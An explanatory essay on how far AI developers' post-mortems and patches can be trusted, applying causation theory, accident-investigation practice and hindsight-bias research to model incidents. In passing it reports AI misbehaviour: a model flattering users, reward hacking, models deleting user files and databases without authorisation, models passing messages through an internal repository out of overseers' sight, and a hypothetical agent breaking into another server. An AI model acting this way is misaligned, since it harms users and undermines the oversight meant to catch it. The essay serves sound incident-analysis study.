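# Trusting post-incident explanations and patches for AI model failures

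## What do AI companies publish after a model misbehaves?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents run on such models. An incident occurs when a model, in use or under test, does something its developer did not want and has to respond to. The model may flatter people who came for honest advice, delete files it had no permission to touch, or yield to a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Large developers now often respond by publishing a post-incident explanation and shipping a patch. The explanation, which engineers call a "post-mortem", is people's account of what happened and why, not anything the model writes about its own behaviour. A patch is any change meant to stop the failure recurring, whether to the model, its instructions, its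 filters or its surroundings.

How far should anyone trust these explanations and patches? An explanation may name a factor that had nothing to do with the failure, or one that mattered only in combination with others. A patch may stop the failure for reasons its developers don't understand, stop only the example that users complained about, or break something else. Philosophical theories of causation and the long literature on accident investigation both bear on this question. So do the AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 that developers explained, sometimes more than once, and experiments on what patches repair and what they damage.

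### How a model is made and what surrounds it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Large models can train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, according to Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the process with a line from Hamlet. If the model confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the", a formula called the loss function returns a high number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that "be" is more likely next time. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a text but is poor at refusing harmful requests.

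Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Internet text seldom looks like an assistant answering someone, as a BYU-Idaho teaching page notes, so developers assemble thousands of instructions paired with ideal answers and train the model on those. They then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in plain terms. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of response that scored well more likely. The signals can represent correctness, helpfulness, safety or whether users liked the answer, and the balance among them shapes the model's final behaviour.

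A fault can enter at any of these points. The pretraining text may be skewed. Existing models write some of the example answers, so a new model may pick up their faults. A reward signal may favor behavior its designers did not intend, and researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score through such behavior. OpenAI also builds each update from many small changes that its staff test separately and then combine, so a fault can come from the combination alone. The company suspected this had happened when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively.

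Most people use an AI model as part of a larger system. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before whatever the user types, and filters screen both the input and the output. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered arrangement in which fast classifiers do this screening, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and logs are reviewed periodically for failures that the fast classifiers missed. Many models can also use tools, such as web search, or run code.

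Any of this can produce behaviour that looks like the model's own. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. According to CSET, the refusals came from a layer around the model that filtered or rewrote its answers, and they disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves.

Developers also try to isolate the environments where they train and test models, but the isolation can fail. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had used an internal software repository to pass requests and answers between training samples that should have had no contact (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

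### What each kind of patch changes

The least selective patch is a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the model or system. It undoes everything in the update, so a company can use it without knowing which change did the harm. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, and the company was still working out the cause after it finished. A successful rollback shows little more than that something in the update contributed to the failure.

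Editing the system prompt is quicker, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever tendency it had, with an instruction to restrain it. Small edits can also have large effects. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was preparing to release a model that tended to be wordy. Its engineers added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and found that the new line had caused a 3 per cent drop on one test of programming. They withdrew it four days after it shipped.

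Targeted fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples chosen to remove one fault, changes the model's weights. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so the training can affect more than that fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of training having effects beyond its target. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward applied only when that personality was on, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. A correction can presumably spread in the same way.

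The goblin repair also shows that some patches reach further than others. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But the next model, GPT-5.5, had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model staff relied on an instruction added in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

An input or output filter is a separate program that reads the request or the answer and blocks what it recognises. It doesn't change the model's weights or instructions, so the model itself is as likely as before to produce the blocked content, and anything the filter doesn't recognise gets through.

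The remaining option is to fix problems in what surrounds the model, such as bugs, default settings, permissions, and network access. Claude Code again provides an example. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive to users until engineers fixed the bug, which required no change to the model.

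Developers often combine these measures, a strategy called defence in depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the aim is to limit the impact when an individual safeguard fails. This is sensible protection, but if a developer releases five changes together and the failure stops, that alone doesn't show which of them stopped it. CSET also warns that the causes of misbehaviour are so intertwined that a fix may not work, and may open the system to a new kind of attack.

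### Three claims in one document

In a typical post-mortem, a company explains what happened and why, and claims that its fix will prevent a recurrence. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, say an official response may contain much the same three things. Such responses used to be rare. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers the 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. Those five expressed an intention to learn but didn't indicate what the company had learned or would do differently.

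That count is a poor guide to 2026, because the database depends on press coverage and AI companies have since published far fuller accounts. Outsiders still see only some of the incidents. OpenAI's September disclosure covered six. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. The two figures measure different things, and many of the cases may need no public explanation, but outsiders can't judge whether the published ones are typical.

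Anthropic's post on Claude Code makes all three claims, with different evidence for each. It gives dates, version numbers and a list of affected products to show what happened, and it reports an experiment to explain why in the case of the system prompt. For the future, it promises that more staff will use the public version of the tool, that every change to the prompt will go through a broad set of tests, and that releases will be gradual. Anthropic promises only to make similar problems "much less likely". Logs can often establish what happened. Explaining why requires knowing something about what would have happened otherwise, which formal tests of causation are designed to determine. The claim that a fix will hold is a prediction, and it matters most for cases the fix's designers hadn't seen.

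Suppose an airline's chatbot promises refunds that the airline's rules forbid. The company announces that this happened in 400 conversations, starting on a Monday. It blames a sentence that an engineer added to the system prompt that morning, "put the customer first", and says it has deleted the sentence, so the chatbot will not make such promises again. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

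- Suppose that only the account of what happened is true. There were 400 conversations and they did start on Monday, but the cause was a search tool that had begun feeding the model an outdated refund policy. Restarting the system to install the new prompt happened to clear the old policy from the tool's memory. Next month the tool will fetch the same old page, and the promises will start again.
- Suppose instead that only the cause is right. The sentence did it, but the company searched its English conversations and missed 900 in Spanish. The template for new releases still contains the sentence, too, so the next release brings the promises back.
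- Or suppose that only the prediction is right. The promises began on the Friday, before the sentence existed, and the outdated policy caused them. This time the restart replaced that policy for good. The promises never return, the company credits its deleted sentence, and nobody looks at the search tool.

The last version is the difficult one in practice because stopping the failure seems to confirm the explanation. The correct date would have disproved the explanation immediately, but people have little reason to check it once the failure has stopped.

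### Who relies on the claims, and what they stand to lose

Readers of a post-mortem have to take much of it on trust. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), developers may have information that others lack, including details of the system and the model's chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning towards an answer or action).

Ordinary users mostly want to know whether the fault is fixed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If the company wrongly says it has fixed the flattery, someone who believes this and starts relying on ChatGPT again may get bad advice on an important decision and have no reason to suspect it.

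Businesses and programmers who build on a model also need to know the cause so they can decide what to change on their own side. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and entire databases without authorisation, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). A customer should cut the model's access if such a failure comes from how the model interprets permissions, but rewording may be enough if the cause was one badly worded instruction. A customer who acts on the wrong explanation can lose more data. Having no explanation also hurts customers. For the seven weeks before Anthropic explained the decline in Claude Code, users assumed the problem was their own, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026).

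Regulators receive separate explanations. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a provider reporting a serious incident must give the EU's AI Office a root cause analysis and a description of its response, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers using the European Commission's reporting template initially give only the likely cause, then give the definitive one in a final report. A regulator who accepts a wrong cause may close the case while the hazard remains, and has no reason to look for that hazard in other companies' products.

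These reports go to the authorities, not the public, and plenty of misbehaviour falls outside the legal categories. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events such as OpenAI's agents using a wiki as their own message board. After such incidents, outsiders may learn only what the company chooses to publish.

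That includes rival developers, who train their models in broadly similar ways and could use the warning. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, gave this as a reason for the September disclosures, telling Fried and Sabin that it was "really important to share what we're learning". If the explanation in a post-mortem is mistaken, engineers at another company may check their own system for the fault it named, not find it, and conclude that they are safe.

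## What must be true for an explanation to identify the cause?

When an airline blames a sentence in its chatbot's prompt for 400 mistaken refund promises, it makes a claim about what the chatbot would have told the same customers without that sentence, in conversations that never happened. The standard way to check such a claim, in law and elsewhere, is the but-for test, under which a factor counts as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. He described a cause as "something that makes a difference", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

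The test applies to particular events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about what gave one man cancer last year. A post-incident explanation is the second kind of claim. Even if prompts urging generosity tend to make chatbots promise too much, this prompt may not have caused these 400 promises.

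Whoever applies the test also has to decide what else would have been different without the factor. On Lewis's theory, the past stays as it was until just before the factor appears. Suppose the airline added its sentence, "put the customer first", as part of a marketing campaign that also caused a surge in refund requests. Removing the sentence would leave both the campaign and the surge in place. Lewis's theory therefore rules out the inference that without the sentence there would have been no campaign, and so no surge.

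### When either factor would have been enough

The best-known difficulty with the but-for test is what philosophers call preemption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

The same thing could happen to the airline. Suppose its search tool gave the model an outdated refund policy, and the model relied on it in all 400 conversations. With an up-to-date policy, the model would still have promised the same refunds because of the sentence in the prompt. When engineers correct the policy, the promises continue, so the engineers conclude that the old policy was harmless, even though it caused all 400 of the original promises.

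Lewis dealt with preemption by looking for a chain of events in which each link passes the but-for test. In one standard example, two assassins take aim, and the second lowers his gun when he sees the first pull her trigger. From then on, the victim's death depends on the bullet in the air, which would not be there if the first assassin had not fired. This works because the second assassin gives up early. Billy never gives up, so the bottle's breaking never depends on Suzy's rock. Lewis later revised the theory substantially.

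Halpern and Judea Pearl took another route. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. Under Halpern's 2015 version of their definition, a factor is a cause of a failure if three conditions hold:

1. The factor and the failure both occurred.
2. There is some set of other facts (possibly empty) such that, with those facts held as they actually were, changing the factor would have removed the failure.
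3. The factor contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

In the rock example, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the bottle's survival depend on Billy's throw. The airline could likewise resolve its confusion if it could establish that the sentence played no part in the 400 answers. That is much harder than seeing a rock miss a bottle, because the text the model was processing contained both the sentence and the policy.

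Sometimes two factors act at the same time and either would have been enough. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) discusses a barn where lightning strikes the straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into it. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer in such cases. Under Halpern's definition, the two factors together are the cause, and each alone is only part of it. This answer is useful for planning a repair because removing only one factor would not change the outcome.

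Halpern doesn't claim to have found the right definition of causation, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. If the only variables are "Suzy throws", "Billy throws" and "the bottle shatters", the investigator can't distinguish the two throws. Suzy's throw can be identified as the cause only after someone adds a variable for whose rock hit.

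### When the factors do harm only together

Mackie's main example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie takes the experts to mean that the short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire, or an INUS condition for short. Later work has repeatedly used this idea. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), for example, lists a 2021 refinement by Beckers that treats a cause as a necessary element of a set of factors sufficient for the outcome.

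Accident investigators often find such combinations. In July 1999, a fire broke out in the engine room of the cargo ship Nanticoke. Fuel had sprayed from a badly sealed filter onto a hot surface, probably either an exposed tap or an uncovered exhaust manifold. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter from a handbook on accident reporting, treats the leak and the hot surface as each necessary for the fire and together sufficient to cause it.

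Here the but-for test gives too many answers. The leak and the hot surface both pass, and so does the lack of spare gaskets on board, if a new gasket would have sealed the filter. In Mackie's house, the missing sprinkler also passes. An investigator who names one of these as "the cause" is choosing among several true answers, and the choice depends on what they are comparing the failure with.

### Four levels at which a cause can be named

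The "causal field" is Mackie's term for the range of cases that an investigator compares. Suppose a man who was exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now and didn't before, but it can't explain why he has it when other people exposed to the same radiation don't, because everyone in that comparison received it.

Explanations of AI failures vary in the same way. People name causes at four levels, and each level suits a different comparison. The answers in this table are invented, but all four could be true of the airline at once.

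| Level | The comparison | A possible answer for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Origin in training | Why does this model make false promises when another model with the same prompt doesn't? | The people who rated answers during training preferred ones that pleased the customer |
| Mechanism inside the network | How does the model get from this message to a promise? | Internal activity that tracks a customer's distress makes a promise more likely |
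| Trigger in the input | Why did this conversation go wrong when most went well? | The customer mentioned a death in the family |
| Organisational lapse | Why did this fault reach customers when the airline caught others before launch? | Nobody tested the chatbot on refund questions |

The raters' preferences affect every conversation the model has, so they can't explain why 400 conversations went wrong and thousands didn't. The customer's bereavement can explain that difference, but not why another company's model would have handled the same message correctly. Two accounts of an incident may therefore give different causes without contradicting each other.

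A fault's cause and its repair can be at different levels. For example, the goblin metaphors came from training, but OpenAI restrained them in GPT-5.5 with an instruction. A new test before launch would correct an organisational lapse and help catch the next fault, but it would leave this one in the model.

An organisational lapse is usually something that people failed to do, and philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes. Some theories require a physical process running from cause to effect. Others, notably James Woodward's, treat a cause as something one could change to change the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a gardener who fails to water a plant. On Woodward's view, this failure is a cause of the plant's death because the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it. Woodward's view seems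 better for safety work, but it makes it easy to blame a missing test after any failure. The missing test is a cause only if the test would have caught the fault, which a company can check by running it on the version that failed.

### When the failure happens only some of the time

Failure in a language model is usually a matter of probability, unlike in the examples of rocks and short circuits, where it seems to be a matter of yes or no. The model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce a false promise one time and a correct answer the next. The failure might have happened even without the suspected factor, but with a lower probability.

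Lewis extended the theory in 1986 to cases where the outcome depends on chance. Imagine a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter registers a set number of clicks within ten minutes. Someone turns a dial to lower that number, and the bomb explodes. It might have exploded anyway, but turning the dial was still a cause, because the chance of an explosion would have been much lower without it.

Pearl's *probability of necessity* puts a number on this. It is the probability that the failure would not have happened without the factor, given that the factor was present and the failure did happen. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions it follows from the failure rates alone:

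PN = (p1 − p0) / p1

Here p1 is the failure rate with the factor and p0 is the rate without it. Suppose the airline's chatbot makes false promises in 6% of refund conversations with the "customer first" sentence in its prompt, and in 2% without it. Then PN is (6 − 2) / 6, or two thirds. In 10,000 conversations with the sentence, 600 fail. Without it, about 200 would have failed. If those 200 are all among the 600, the other 400, or two thirds of the failures, would not have failed without the sentence.

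One assumption is no confounding, meaning that conversations with and without the factor were otherwise equally likely to fail. Suppose the airline used the sentence only in the evening, when more stranded passengers write in, and that evening conversations would have failed 4% of the time even without the sentence. Comparing evening with daytime still gives 6% against 2%, but the right comparison is 6% against 4%, which lowers PN to one third.

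The other assumption is that the factor never prevents a failure. This is doubtful for a sentence in a prompt. "Put the customer first" might lead the model to pass some upset customers to a human colleague, and so avoid making them promises. In that case, some of the 200 failures that occur without the sentence are not among the 600 that occur with it, and the sentence caused more than 400 of the 600. If it prevented all 200, it caused all 600. Without this assumption, then, PN could be anywhere from two thirds to 1. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when exposure to something more than doubles the risk of harm. If there is no confounding, doubling the failure rate guarantees that PN is at least one half, and the airline's sentence tripled the rate.

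The same rates give a very different number for the opposite question, which is how likely adding the sentence would be to spoil a conversation that went well without it. Tian and Pearl call this the *probability of sufficiency*, and under the same assumptions it is (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0). For the airline that is 4 / 98, or about 4%. An outsider who pastes the sentence into a few ordinary conversations will therefore probably see nothing go wrong, but that wouldn't show that the airline's explanation is false.

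All this describes the failures as a group, but a customer may want to know what caused one particular promise. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the conversation without the sentence but with the same random draws. Something close to this is possible because a model can choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes reusing the original random numbers after making a change, so that any difference in the text comes from the change. If nobody kept the numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers possible values from the text itself. The answer still depends on an assumption about how the model uses randomness to choose tokens, because other methods with the same probabilities could produce a different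 text after the same change.

### Why a successful rollback does not single out a cause

Now suppose that an update contains two changes, A and B. A is a new reward signal and B is a new line in the system prompt. Engineers later measure how often each version fails:

| Version | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 1% |
| A alone | 1% |
| B alone | 1% |
| Both changes | 9% |

Undoing either A or B alone lowers the rate from 9% to 1%. Whichever the engineers undo first will fix the fault, so they will be tempted to name it as the cause and rule out the other. The probability of necessity is the same for both, (9 − 1) / 9, or eight ninths. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the blame.

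Testing A and B separately before release would not have revealed the problem, because each is harmless alone. OpenAI suspected that changes like these had combined to make its GPT-4o update too flattering. Finding the pattern requires comparing all four versions, and ten changes would produce 1,024 versions. If a company undoes A and keeps B because it believes B is harmless, a later change that resembles A may bring the failures back.

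If either change were enough by itself, the rates would be 1% with neither change and 9% in the other three versions. The engineers could then undo A, see no improvement, restore it, undo B, see no improvement again, and wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

A rollback of the whole update gives even less information, because it removes A and B together. Woodward's theory explains what a more informative change would look like. It has to be "surgical", so that it can affect the failure only through the suspected factor. In work with Christopher Hitchcock, Woodward gives four conditions, which the airline could break in four ways when it deletes its sentence:

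- The deletion alone must determine whether the sentence is in the prompt. If an old template keeps putting it back for some customers, the airline is comparing a mixture.
- The deletion must not affect the promises by another route. The restart that cleared the search tool's memory was such a route.
- Whatever led to the deletion must not affect the promises by another route either. If a storm strands thousands of passengers and the airline edits the prompt in response to their complaints, the promises may fall simply because the storm has passed.
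- Other causes of the promises must stay as they were. A colleague who corrects the refund page on the same afternoon spoils the comparison.

During an incident, a company has good reason to ignore all four, because changing several things at once is often the quickest way to stop the harm.

A filter can work as a patch without changing the cause of the failure. Suppose the airline adds one that blocks 95% of false promises before customers see them. The model still writes false promises in 6% of refund conversations, but customers now see them in 0.3%. If the airline measures only what customers see, it will record a 95% improvement, although the reason the model makes the promises hasn't changed. If someone switches the filter off, customers will see all the promises again. A filter would have blocked most of the false promises in the original incident, so its absence passes the but-for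 test for those cases. But its absence explains only why the promises reached customers, not why the model wrote them.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Engineers need to know what will make a failure happen again in order to study it, and what to change in order to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are separate questions and that the answer to one can't be deduced from the answer to the other. The researchers define an explanation for each question and test their method on simulated self-driving cars. Each car follows a track with obstacles, steered by a neural network that the researchers treat as a black box.

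A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when they are the only ones on the track. A *necessary explanation* is a set whose removal from the full track stops the car from crashing in the same way. In both cases, the set must contain no obstacle that could be left out. In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce this crash, but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, even though those two can't produce the crash by themselves.

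The two-change example works the same way. If the changes cause failures only together, engineers need both to reproduce the failures but can prevent them by undoing either one. If either change is enough to cause the failures, engineers can reproduce them with just one but have to undo both to prevent them. An explanation that a company found by reproducing a failure may therefore be correct and still lead to a patch that doesn't work.

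Finding necessary explanations takes many simulations, since 19 obstacles can form more than half a million sets. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search with an algorithm that first removes random groups of obstacles, 50 times in the main experiment, and records which removals change the outcome. It then ranks the obstacles by *responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that included the obstacle and whose removal changed the outcome. An obstacle that matters by itself scores 1, and one that matters only as part of a pair scores one half. Finally, the algorithm removes obstacles in order of rank until the crash no longer happens, then drops from the explanation any obstacles that didn't need to be removed to prevent the crash.

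The researchers tried this on 1,500 crashes, 100 for each of 15 track designs in two simulators. They did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car had hit, because that would have been a trivial answer. For every track design and number of obstacles, the algorithm needed fewer simulations on average than a search through all sets in order of size. The reduction varied widely. On one track in the simpler simulator, LiteRacer, the average fell from 447 simulations to 97, while on one in the more demanding MetaDrive it fell only from 340 to 324.

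They then used the explanations to look for a similar scene in which the car avoids the original crash, moving only obstacles that belonged to a necessary explanation. They compared this with an existing method called DeCaF and with random changes, allowing each method 400 simulations. In LiteRacer, both their method and random changes always succeeded, but the methods differed in how much they altered the scene. On one winding track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 for their method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. In MetaDrive, no method succeeded every time, but theirs had the highest success rate in every setting. Like the rollback, the LiteRacer result suggests that it can be easy to find some change that stops a failure, but that finding a small one takes more work.

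By definition, removing a correct necessary explanation from the scene only stops the car from failing in the same way, so the car might still hit a different obstacle. The explanation also concerns the scene, which corresponds to the trigger in the input, and removing it doesn't change the network that steered into the obstacle. The search would be harder with language models. The researchers could remove any obstacle without moving the others, and they assumed that the same scene always gives the same result. But deleting a phrase from a prompt can change the meaning of the words around it, and because the model's answers vary, an investigator would have to run each shortened prompt many times to learn whether the failure rate had fallen.

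## How does knowing the outcome distort an investigation?

Engineers can rerun a driving simulation or a prompt to learn what made a system fail. Most investigations also have to explain what people did, such as why somebody approved an update or dismissed an alert. Investigators can't rerun those decisions, so they have to work from records and memories, and they already know the outcome.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent in an isolated environment. At two o'clock the monitoring software raises an alert about an unexpected network request. The engineer on duty reads it and lets the test continue. By six the agent has broken into another company's server. The post-mortem includes the sentence "The intrusion would not have happened if the engineer had stopped the test." This passes the but-for test and is probably true. It also makes the engineer look careless, but some of that impression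 may come from knowing that the break-in followed.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. The classic evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first experiment, students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some read only the passage, while others also read a sentence that presented one of four outcomes as the true one: a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff assigned these outcomes at random, so most were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

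Students who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 of these comparisons across four events. In all of them, the outcome seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and students who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. This second effect may be more serious for an investigation, because investigators have to choose which facts to pursue.

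To test whether the students were just learning, reasonably, from the outcome, Fischhoff asked a second group to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The average difference fell only to 9.2 points. A third group tried to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points in the same direction. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had occurred. An engineer who tells an investigator "I had a bad feeling about that alert" may likewise be sincere but misremember what they thought at the time.

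Hindsight bias is probably real, but its average size is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, and of nobody in some conditions. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about the same size. With an effect this large, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than roughly 65% of people who don't know it do. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories, which resemble an incident investigation, than for general-knowledge questions.

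*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's database, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a combined estimate of 0.12. Both failed attempts involved depressive symptoms and reported their results in almost the same words, so they may share data.

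An average may also understate hindsight bias for the worst incidents. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its judged odds rose when people believed it had happened.

### Judging a decision by its result

Someone can know exactly how risky a decision was and still think worse of it because it turned out badly. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in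 both versions. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but all seven had let outcomes affect theirs.

The original experiment had a small sample of twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found a strong effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

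Knowing the outcome also biases experts who review work in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The share of reviewers' ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

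If the agent in the example had reached only an empty test machine, reviewers might well have accepted the engineer's decision. So a company that investigates only harmful incidents will tend to find careless work in them, without learning how often the same kind of work caused no harm.

### How "if only" thinking selects a cause

After an accident, people often say it wouldn't have happened "if only" something had been different. This is an informal but-for test, and many different factors could pass it. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) reviews earlier research finding that people tend to choose a human action over a non-human factor that played the same causal role. One explanation is that it's easier to imagine a person acting differently than to imagine a different machine, even though the machine may be easier to change.

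Morris and colleagues tested whether this choice also affects the repair. They wrote a story about a factory that alters its assembly line to build a new lawn mower. The mowers now reach workers at irregular intervals, so experienced workers have started reaching up the line to begin early, despite the foreman's warnings. One of them, Paul, loses his balance and knocks a mower onto delicate instruments. Fifty-four undergraduates compared two general remedies, rating changing the work environment 5.51 out of 7 for effectiveness and changing the workers 3.31. Just 13% rated changing the workers as the better plan.

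The researchers then asked 58 management students to complete the sentence "If only ..., this accident would not have happened" before they proposed a remedy. Nearly half wrote about Paul's action, and 56% of those students proposed changing the workers' behaviour, compared with 13% of those who wrote about the assembly line.

Some people may blame workers at every stage, so a further experiment controlled what the "if only" sentence was about. Of the participants who had to begin with "If only the worker", 24% preferred to change the workers, compared with 9% of those who began with "If only the assembly line" and 12% of those who wrote no such sentence. Writing about a remedy first made no difference to other participants' "if only" thoughts, which suggests that the thoughts influence the remedy and not the reverse.

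The 62 participants in the assigned-sentence experiment were split among three groups, and most people in every group still preferred to redesign the line. The worker group differed significantly from the assembly-line group, but not from the group that wrote no sentence. The evidence that a question's wording can influence which remedy people choose is therefore stronger than the evidence that "if only" thinking is worse than no such thinking.

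Something similar may happen with AI agents. Someone who thinks "if only the agent had not sent that request" might propose more training for the model, while someone who thinks "if only the test machine had been unable to reach the internet" might propose a change to the network. Morris and colleagues studied only human workers, so it's a guess that people treat an agent's action the way they treat Paul's.

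### Three traps in the Asiana 214 report

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed on the runway at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board ended its report with 30 conclusions. Johan Bergström, who leads a master's programme in human factors and systems safety at Lund University, uses some of them to illustrate three traps in accident investigation in a video that Adaptive Capacity Labs transcribed.

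The first trap is *counterfactual reasoning*, in which investigators discuss events that never took place. The board wrote that the crew knew the plane was low and slow but did not begin a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) until it was too late. Bergström objects that the board is analysing an imaginary flight and neglecting why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time.

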